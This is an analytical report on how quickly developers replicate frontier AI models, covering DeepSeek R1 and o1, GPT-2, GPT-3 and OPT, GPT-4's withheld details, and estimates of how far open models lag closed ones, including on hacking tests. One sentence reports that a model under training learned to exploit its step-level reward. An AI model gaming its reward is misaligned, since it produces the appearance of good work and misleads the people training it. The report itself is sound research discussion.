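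The finished R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. R1 was slightly behind o1 on competitive programming and four points behind on graduate-level science questions. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems could not have been in R1's training data, it solved 75% and o1 solved 80%. So R1 had nearly caught up with o1, but by then OpenAI had announced o3, which it said solved 96.7% of the 2024 problems.

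### The methods that failed

DeepSeek also reported two methods that had not worked for it, which could save other followers a lot of compute. One was the step-level reward model from "Let's Verify Step by Step". DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Models didn't label steps reliably, and people were too slow to label enough of them. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward. DeepSeek still thought such a reward model was good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used it in the paper.

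DeepSeek's other failed method was tree search. A Go player has a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can choose from a whole vocabulary at every token, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but this tended to leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network to evaluate unfinished solutions, which DeepSeek couldn't keep improving. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove either method hopeless, and Microsoft's results with rStar-Math support this.

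Published research had therefore misled followers as well as helped them. OpenAI's best-known paper on mathematical reasoning before o1 was about step-level rewards, and the followers who relied on it most spent their time on a method that DeepSeek and Moonshot did without.

### Why did it take only four months?

One explanation is that the method OpenAI kept secret was already mostly public. Google had published chain-of-thought prompting, STaR had shown that a model can learn from its own correct solutions, and DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before the o1 announcement. The final training runs were also short. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and another 80 hours to train R1, less than twelve days in total. It estimated the cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model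 Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds about $6 million for the base model, so the reinforcement learning was roughly a twentieth of the total cost.

But if the ingredients were public in February 2024, it is odd that no outsider had released a comparable model by September. The lack of a good enough base model probably explains part of the delay. DeepSeek finished V3 only in December 2024, and its experiments with smaller models had failed. This doesn't explain why several developers produced reasoning models within a few months of each other, starting from base models of very different sizes.

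OpenAI's announcement better explains the replication of o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect to the four-minute mile. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others are willing to put serious effort into it. Before o1, a company considering a large reinforcement learning run had to weigh it against many other uses of the same chips, without knowing whether longer reasoning would keep improving results. The two graphs in OpenAI's announcement removed much of that doubt. In the first version of its paper, DeepSeek credited o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought.

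The announcement gave followers a hint about where to look, but they still had to find out which method worked. The attempts with tree search show that OpenAI's graphs were not enough to identify it. DeepSeek, which had experience in reinforcement learning, needed only a few months to find it, while a company without that experience might have needed much longer. Such a quick replication probably required both the announcement and the earlier public research, which seem to have determined, respectively, when it happened and who could do it.

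OpenAI had the method to itself for longer than those four months, because it had developed o1 in secret before announcing it.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's answers?

A third explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on text from OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed this. Such distillation would have been much cheaper than discovering the method.

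DeepSeek answered during the peer review of its paper, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Scientific American, it told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text there. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, it wrote that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly gained some of their knowledge, but that it had not deliberately added such text during the final phase of pretraining.

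DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, so it doesn't rule out that other OpenAI output influenced R1. Outsiders can't check it fully because DeepSeek has not published the training data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

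To address the question, DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's answers. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's answers, but weaker evidence about R1, which scored more than three times as high and started from a base model with later data.

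OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning makes large-scale copying less likely, since customers could collect only answers and summaries. DeepSeek also said it was difficult to use o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's test scores from OpenAI's reports. A determined company could presumably have gotten access anyway. But in November 2024 the Shanghai Jiao Tong group reported that it had fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of samples obtained through o1's interface, and that the model beat o1-preview on AIME.

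Many others have since got similar, if smaller, gains from reinforcement learning alone, which is the strongest reason to doubt that copying explains R1. Epoch AI also thinks distillation is unlikely to fully explain how a model learns to reason across many kinds of tasks, because this usually takes large-scale trial and error by the model itself. OpenAI's text may have made V3 a somewhat better starting point, but it probably did not replace the reinforcement learning.

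One of DeepSeek's comparisons suggests that OpenAI was right to see the raw reasoning as valuable. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, trained on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, scored 72.6%. If o1 had shown its full reasoning, followers could have trained their own models on it in September 2024. DeepSeek made this possible with R1 in January 2025, when it released the model's weights and let anyone generate as much of its reasoning as they wanted.

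### What developers have disclosed since

The first version of DeepSeek's paper left out most of the settings. The referees asked for more detail, and later versions give the learning rates, batch sizes and number of training problems, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming. They also give the clip setting, ε, which DeepSeek calls crucial. PPO users often set it to about 0.2, but DeepSeek used 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. At that value, the clip affects only good answers that have become more than 11 times as likely. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, the referee Subbarao Kambhampati said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

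Other developers had filled some of the gaps before then. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, with code and data. Their plain version of GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same model. They reached 50% after several changes, such as raising the upper clipping limit and skipping questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers in Singapore found a flaw in the original GRPO loss. It averages over the length of each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This flaw may have caused some of the growth in answer length that DeepSeek interpreted as deeper thinking.

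Later papers, which the leading companies could also read, covered bigger training runs and tasks that require tools. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that post-training had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, and it described more than 1,800 practice environments. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

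OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still publish much less in return. As of 2026, they do not disclose the algorithms, settings, problems and environments they use to train their best reasoning models, or how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI let people read the full reasoning of its weaker gpt-oss models but did not publish the training recipe.

DeepSeek also withholds some things. Five days after R1's release, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who rate the openness of AI models for the European Open Source AI Index, found that DeepSeek had published neither its training data nor enough code to repeat the training. They suspect this is deliberate. If DeepSeek's main advantage is its carefully selected data, it can publish its techniques without worrying that a competitor will soon use them to build something better. The *Nature* version of the R1 paper added only samples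 of the data.

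## What papers leave out, and what replication took

Most papers on large models leave out more than DeepSeek's R1 paper did. They give the settings that worked but seldom the ones that failed, and they rarely explain how the developer chose its training text, fixed a training run that was going wrong or scored the finished model.

Cottier checked what the developers of the nine models in his study had disclosed:

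| What developers published | Projects, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Architecture, hyperparameters and training process | 9 |
| Training code | 4 |
| Complete training dataset | 1 |

The one complete dataset belonged to GPT-NeoX-20B, which the volunteers of EleutherAI built while trying to replicate GPT-3.

Rethink Priorities also estimates how much these gaps hinder replication, though its figures are one researcher's best guesses. Knowing all the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saves a follower about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. Missing code matters more, at least to a beginner. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months (with a range of one to six), but it delayed Meta, which had more engineers and more experience, by only two weeks. The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to clean one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks.

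### Published improvements that don't carry over

Developers mostly publish changes that improved their own models. Readers can't tell how many other changes they tried, or how much tuning the successful ones needed. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 published changes to the transformer, counting the unmodified model as a twentieth. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model of each version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and compared average accuracy on 12 tests. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance.

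Only two changes still showed an improvement after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. One of them failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Five changes made the model clearly worse, including two that well-known open models use in some form. ByteDance's hyper-connections lowered accuracy by 2 points, and a version of Moonshot's Attention Residuals lowered it by 6.

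Moonshot probably didn't see losses like that in its own tests, since it put Attention Residuals into Kimi K3. The method may help only in larger models, or it may need settings that Zhao and colleagues didn't use, since they didn't tune settings for each method. DeepSeek added a constraint to hyper-connections because the original version was unstable. A follower that copies the formula but keeps the rest of its own recipe may therefore get a worse model and wrongly conclude that the idea is useless.

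### Evaluation code

A follower also needs to know whether the replication succeeded, which can be hard to tell. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, and in *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) tried to copy OpenAI's test procedure. On MultiRC, a reading test, they couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's interface. They suspected that OpenAI had tested it differently.

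Developers also picked different tests. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) tested 30 models from 12 developers, including GPT-3 and BLOOM, on the same 16 core sets of tasks. Earlier published results covered only 17.9% of these combinations of model and task, and several models had essentially no public results.

Training loss is not a safe substitute for measuring accuracy. In the Tencent experiments, a model with one variant of attention had a loss only 2.4% higher than the ordinary model's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

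### GPT-2

OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried about misuse. About six months later, a group at Brown University released its own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modeling could replicate the model. The group started from the public code for Grover, a similar model, and hardly changed its hyperparameters. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it.

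The students had the most trouble with the data. OpenAI had said that it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but it had said little about how it cleaned them. The students wrote their own filters and tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers questions, but never reached them. Samples that OpenAI released later showed that it had kept documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, while the students had thrown out everything under 128 tokens and set no upper limit.

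It didn't seem to matter much. Gokaslan and colleagues report that their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. They argue that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, and that an "overwhelming number" of people could copy it. They are persuasive on the first point, but on the second they overlook the $50,000, which few students can get from Google.

Compute didn't solve everything either. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt that year, describes the documentation for TPUs, Google's AI chips, as confusing and often seemingly out of date. The documentation didn't cover many of the problems that came up, so the author had to solve them by trial and error.

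### What it cost to replicate GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Cottier compared OpenAI's project with Meta's:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

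The dollar figures are uncertain, especially OpenAI's total, which could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Cottier got both totals by assuming that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run, so they are not independent evidence that Meta wasted less on experiments.

Most of the saving in the table came from better chips rather than from OpenAI's paper. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Cottier values the hyperparameters published in the paper at about $440,000, though the paper may have been worth more for persuading Meta to start.

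DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave followers another way to save compute, though it came too late for OPT. Rethink Priorities calculated that a follower who used DeepMind's scaling law could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. Epoch AI later corrected the constants in the formula behind that calculation, and with the corrected constants the follower would need about 60% of GPT-3's compute.

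Few developers managed to build a model like GPT-3, even at these prices. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model like it came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and a serious machine-learning operation, sometimes working with a university or a state agency. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with donated computing but stopped at 20 billion parameters.

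OpenAI and DeepMind also gained time by publishing late. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have released the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Cottier thinks both delays slowed followers significantly, but didn't estimate by how much.

### Meta's logbook

Meta published the log its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, says the log is 114 pages long and covers 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The log is one of the few public records of what happens between choosing a model's settings and finishing its training.

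The run used 992 A100 chips. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it manually at least 35 times in about two months. Each time, they ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty servers and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically more than 70 times. The engineers had to take over 100 servers out of use, although the run needed only about 124 at a time, assuming the usual eight chips per server.

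The interruptions caused long delays. The job took 63 days, but would have taken about 34 if the chips had run nonstop at the top speed Meta reported, 147 trillion operations a second per chip. The chips won't always have reached that speed, so some of the difference may be due to slow running rather than stoppages.

The model itself also failed repeatedly. Its loss would suddenly shoot up, and the engineers would restart from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate. They learned to choose a copy from a point where the loss-scaling factor was still at least 1, and after which the activations in the last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. In 16-bit training, the software multiplies the loss by this factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and the factor tended to collapse just when the loss shot up.

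They tried other remedies during the run. They switched to a simpler optimizer, but training soon stopped improving, so they went back to AdamW. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some failures but not others. Moving to a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM helped and also sped up training. They had also left out parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset, because these seemed to make training less stable in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

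When Meta trained OPT, it had OpenAI's hyperparameters for GPT-3 and followed most of them. But its peak learning rate was twice GPT-3's, which may explain some of the trouble. A published setting is only a safe choice for the data, software and number format it came with. Small trial runs don't reveal every problem either, and the limits of transferring small-scale results were one topic of an engineering talk about OPT at @Scale.

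### Same size, different quality

OPT-175B has as many parameters as GPT-3 and BLOOM has slightly more, but neither duplicates GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests when given no worked examples, and did worse on a few. It fell further behind on average when both models were given examples. OPT was much better at recognizing hate speech, which the researchers attributed partly to the unmoderated social media in its training text.

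Many people who used both OPT and GPT-3 thought OPT was much worse than its scores suggested. Cottier had counted OPT as a successful replication because its average score was within two percentage points of GPT-3's. After hearing these complaints, he wrote that he probably wouldn't count it again. That would leave his study with no successful replication of GPT-3 by his strict definition.

*BLOOM* compares its model mainly with OPT. It reports that BLOOM generally did worse than OPT on English language tests when given no examples, and as well or better when given one. Both models averaged close to guessing on many of these tests, so the ranking means little. BLOOM was clearly better at summarizing text in other languages, as one would expect, since only part of its training text was English.

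Parameter count is easy to copy and advertise, but the differences between these models came from the text they were trained on and how they were trained. So in 2022, a follower's claim to have a GPT-3-sized model was weak evidence that it had caught up.

### AlphaFold 2

In one case outside language models, the followers had no paper to work from. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind's full paper came out.

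The academics knew the outline of AlphaFold 2, but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training methods. They knew that it compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, processed them with attention, and predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from the result. Its last part treated a protein the same way regardless of its orientation.

On a measure of how closely a predicted protein shape fits the real one, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI, which read these scores off a graph, also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, so missing information may not explain the whole gap.

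A skilled team thus got most of the way from a bare outline in about half a year. But AlphaFold 2 was remarkable for the last ten points, and the details DeepMind withheld probably did matter for those. The academics were also specialists in protein structure, and a team of good programmers with the same outline would presumably have taken longer.

### Why a second attempt is cheaper

By January 2022 Meta's engineers knew things they had not learned from any paper. This was tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a job and pass on mostly by working together. When the loss jumps, an experienced engineer has a fair idea whether to suspect a chip, a batch of bad text or the learning rate. A reader of the logbook can learn what Meta did about each problem, but still has to recognize which one is occurring in their own run.

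Rethink Priorities estimates that a team building a model like GPT-3 in 2022 needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Money can replace some of this experience, because a team that makes more mistakes mostly needs to buy more compute. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the three to seven best AI developers could have replicated GPT-3, but with $10 million, a team of four with that minimum experience might have been enough.

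Some of this knowledge has since become easier to get. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) offers "do-this-not-that" lessons from real runs, including how to save progress and restart automatically. It comes from a course for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. Others are trying to automate diagnosis. *L4* (2025) analyzes 428 failed training jobs, which used an average of 941 chips each, from a single computing platform to find out what goes wrong and which records engineers use to trace the cause.

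A second developer would have an easier time even without courses or papers. Like the followers of o1, it knows that the goal is reachable. It also has a working product to compare its own with, and usually better chips than the first developer had. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as what most sped up its followers, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. He guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to discover one or the other, with a range of one to 18 months.

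Followers still have to do a lot of research themselves. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open models, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from papers and hints, they could skip most of those experiments.

### Can AI agents do the work?

If an AI agent could read a paper and produce working code, followers would need fewer experienced engineers. OpenAI released a test of this, PaperBench, in April 2025. Agents had to reproduce the main results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writing their own code without looking at the original. The papers' authors helped OpenAI break the work into 8,316 small requirements, and another model graded the agents on each one. OpenAI also had to give the agents notes from the authors clarifying points the papers left vague.

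The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. These scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do today, because the models are now several generations old.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a harder test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference work, without the answers. The agents did all the engineering, which the agents of 2025 could not have done. But the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting studies. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

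Two cases are limited evidence, and replication should suit agents better than open-ended research because a follower knows roughly what the result should look like. The agents struggled to judge whether a result was good, and having a published score or a competitor's product to compare it with makes this easier. Agents therefore probably already reduce the number of engineers a follower needs to turn a paper into code.

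AI agents help less with the kind of trouble Meta had. PaperBench's experiments were small enough to run on one chip, where an agent can try something, fail and try again in an hour. A fault that appears only after three weeks on a thousand chips takes three weeks to find, whether a person or an agent is watching.

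## GPT-4's withheld details and how long open models took to catch up

When Meta trained OPT-175B, it could copy most of the settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. OpenAI published no such settings for GPT-4, which it announced on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long, but only one paragraph describes how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF, all of which most people in the field would have guessed.

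OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute, training method and details of how it built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. It said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

### What OpenAI did publish

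Much of the document consists of test results, which showed followers how good a model they had to build. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 got 86.4% on MMLU, up from 70.0%, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, up from 48.1%. It did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, so OpenAI concluded that pretraining accounted for most of its exam performance. That finding could help competitors decide where to spend their money.

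The most technical part is about prediction. OpenAI had developed training methods that behave predictably across scales, and shortly after the run began it predicted the final loss with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction turned out to be very accurate.

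It then did something similar for HumanEval, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k).

If extra compute halves the left side, a typical pass rate of 25% rises to 50%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for five groups and too optimistic for the easiest. The method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate.

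The GPT-4 Technical Report showed followers that scaling laws still held over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, and that a developer could forecast some useful skills as well as loss. It omitted the scaling-law constants and the amount of compute OpenAI had used, since its graphs set GPT-4's compute to 1.

Outsiders could infer little from the graph. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to work backwards from it using OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that would take about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI now estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much.

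### Sutskever's defense and his critics

The day after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition and safety were self-evident reasons for secrecy. Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that Sutskever said competition mattered more for the time being. GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, he said, and many companies wanted to build the same thing. He said safety would matter more later, when it became easy to do great harm with such models. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

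Sutskever's admission is odd, because he had proposed becoming less open in an email of January 2016. He also treated releasing a model and describing how it works as nearly the same. Anyone who can afford to run a downloaded model can misuse it, but a description of GPT-4's architecture would have helped only companies able to pay for a very large training run. His safety argument is therefore much stronger against releasing weights than against publishing methods. His forecast hasn't come true, since OpenAI itself released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025.

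A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he was more balanced, granting that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating in the companies that build it. He still thought it would be irresponsible to open-source much more powerful future models, but said that existing ones were not that capable. By his own account, then, OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's details mainly from competitors.

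Critics worried more about users and researchers. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic AI complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in the training set, so people couldn't judge where the model was likely to fail. He compared the model to a self-driving car that had never driven in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI and created a popular training tool, accepted that companies have a right to keep secrets. But he thought OpenAI had set a bad precedent, because outside researchers can't suggest fixes for a system they know nothing about.

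Others suspected a legal motive, since the training data probably included copyrighted text. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material. He agreed that outside study of models helps with safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. This only partly answers Falcon, because researchers can have access to a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

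Jess Whittlestone, who headed AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to help decide. Their involvement would address much of the criticism without giving competitors the details. OpenAI's promise to consult outsiders was a partial step toward this, but OpenAI would choose them.

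### When did an open model match GPT-4?

Open models are usually said to have caught up with GPT-4 in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. TIME reported, from an Epoch AI study led by Ben Cottier, that matching the first version of GPT-4 took about 16 months. Cottier said the best open model was then about a year behind the best closed ones. The lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark.

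The date when open models caught up could reasonably be put earlier or later. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the new version scored 121.8 on Epoch AI's combined index, down from 126.0 for the original. According to Epoch AI's October 2025 figures, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had already passed the updated version by June 2024.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, and ran most of the tests themselves. On their average of four benchmarks from the period, Llama 3.1 405B caught up only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model. The first open model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, with 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. They consider GPT-4o a cheaper and faster GPT-4 rather than a much smarter one. On that view, open models took as long as 21 months to catch up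 with GPT-4.

### How researchers measure the lag

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long comparison because once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch finds the highest-scoring open-weight model and counts the days since the best model overall last scored no higher. It then averages these counts over the whole period.

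Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5.1's 149.7 but lower than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore just over five months behind at release, and the lag would grow by a day for every day without a better open model.

Epoch AI's main figure, an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, uses a more lenient test. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI redraws the benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and treats an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the draws. Under the stricter test, which requires the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag was six months. The six-month figure is the better estimate of when a follower has probably caught up, rather than when it might have.

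The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points. The increase is too small to prove much, given how much the result varies with the choice of test.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes a simpler approach with a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. He looks at each open model that set a new record for open models, and asks how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, it was 3.4 months. Counting only from release days makes the lag look shorter than Epoch AI's method does, because it ignores the wait for the next open release. The index also uses recent,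 difficult tests, on which models from 2023 score close to zero, so the early figures are unreliable.

### Private tests and Chinese models

Both indexes probably overstate open models' abilities. If a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them or on similar ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. It had been shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and faults on those servers can lower the scores.

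Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is longer than the three-month lag for open models, even though most of the best open models are now Chinese, because until about mid-2024 the best ones came from Meta and others outside China, and Chinese developers were further behind.

### Cyber tests and the latest figures

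General indexes are a poor measure of dangerous skills, which matter most if the purpose of secrecy is to give people time to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compares open and closed models on hacking. In July 2026 it reported results for 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, where each model had five attempts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

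AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

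A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched the models from just before those jumps. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

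Other estimates for hacking are in the same range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research group, found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 tasks. The most recent estimate is from 16 October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI used a cyber version of its index, which it builds from about fifteen benchmarks, and the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In September it had found a lag of about seven months on a very different test, in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

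| Estimate | Period or date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 with the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, on release day | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
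| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

In 2026, open models seem to trail the leading closed models by roughly five to seven months. The estimates of three or four months come from broad indexes of mostly public tests and from lenient ways of counting. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, says the gap has narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

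### GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 compared

Followers needed less time to match GPT-4 and o1, whose methods OpenAI withheld, than to match GPT-3. If secrecy slows followers, GPT-4 and o1 should have taken longer to match.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | March 2023 | September 2024 |
| Method | Mostly published | Withheld | Withheld |
| First comparable open model | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 |
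| Time to catch up | 23 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| With a stricter comparison | 33 months (LLaMA, February 2023) | 21 months (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | 8.5 months (updated R1, May 2025) |

The last row allows for doubts about the first matches, such as Cottier's about OPT. R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics but was still 12 points behind on the wider set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May. Cloutier and colleagues add that open models matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, after 4.8 months, and conclude that the time to catch up halves with each generation of models. Three generations are few to base such a rule on, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

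The order is the same in both rows, but too many other things changed between 2020 and 2025 to conclude from it that publishing slows followers down or that withholding details doesn't harm them.

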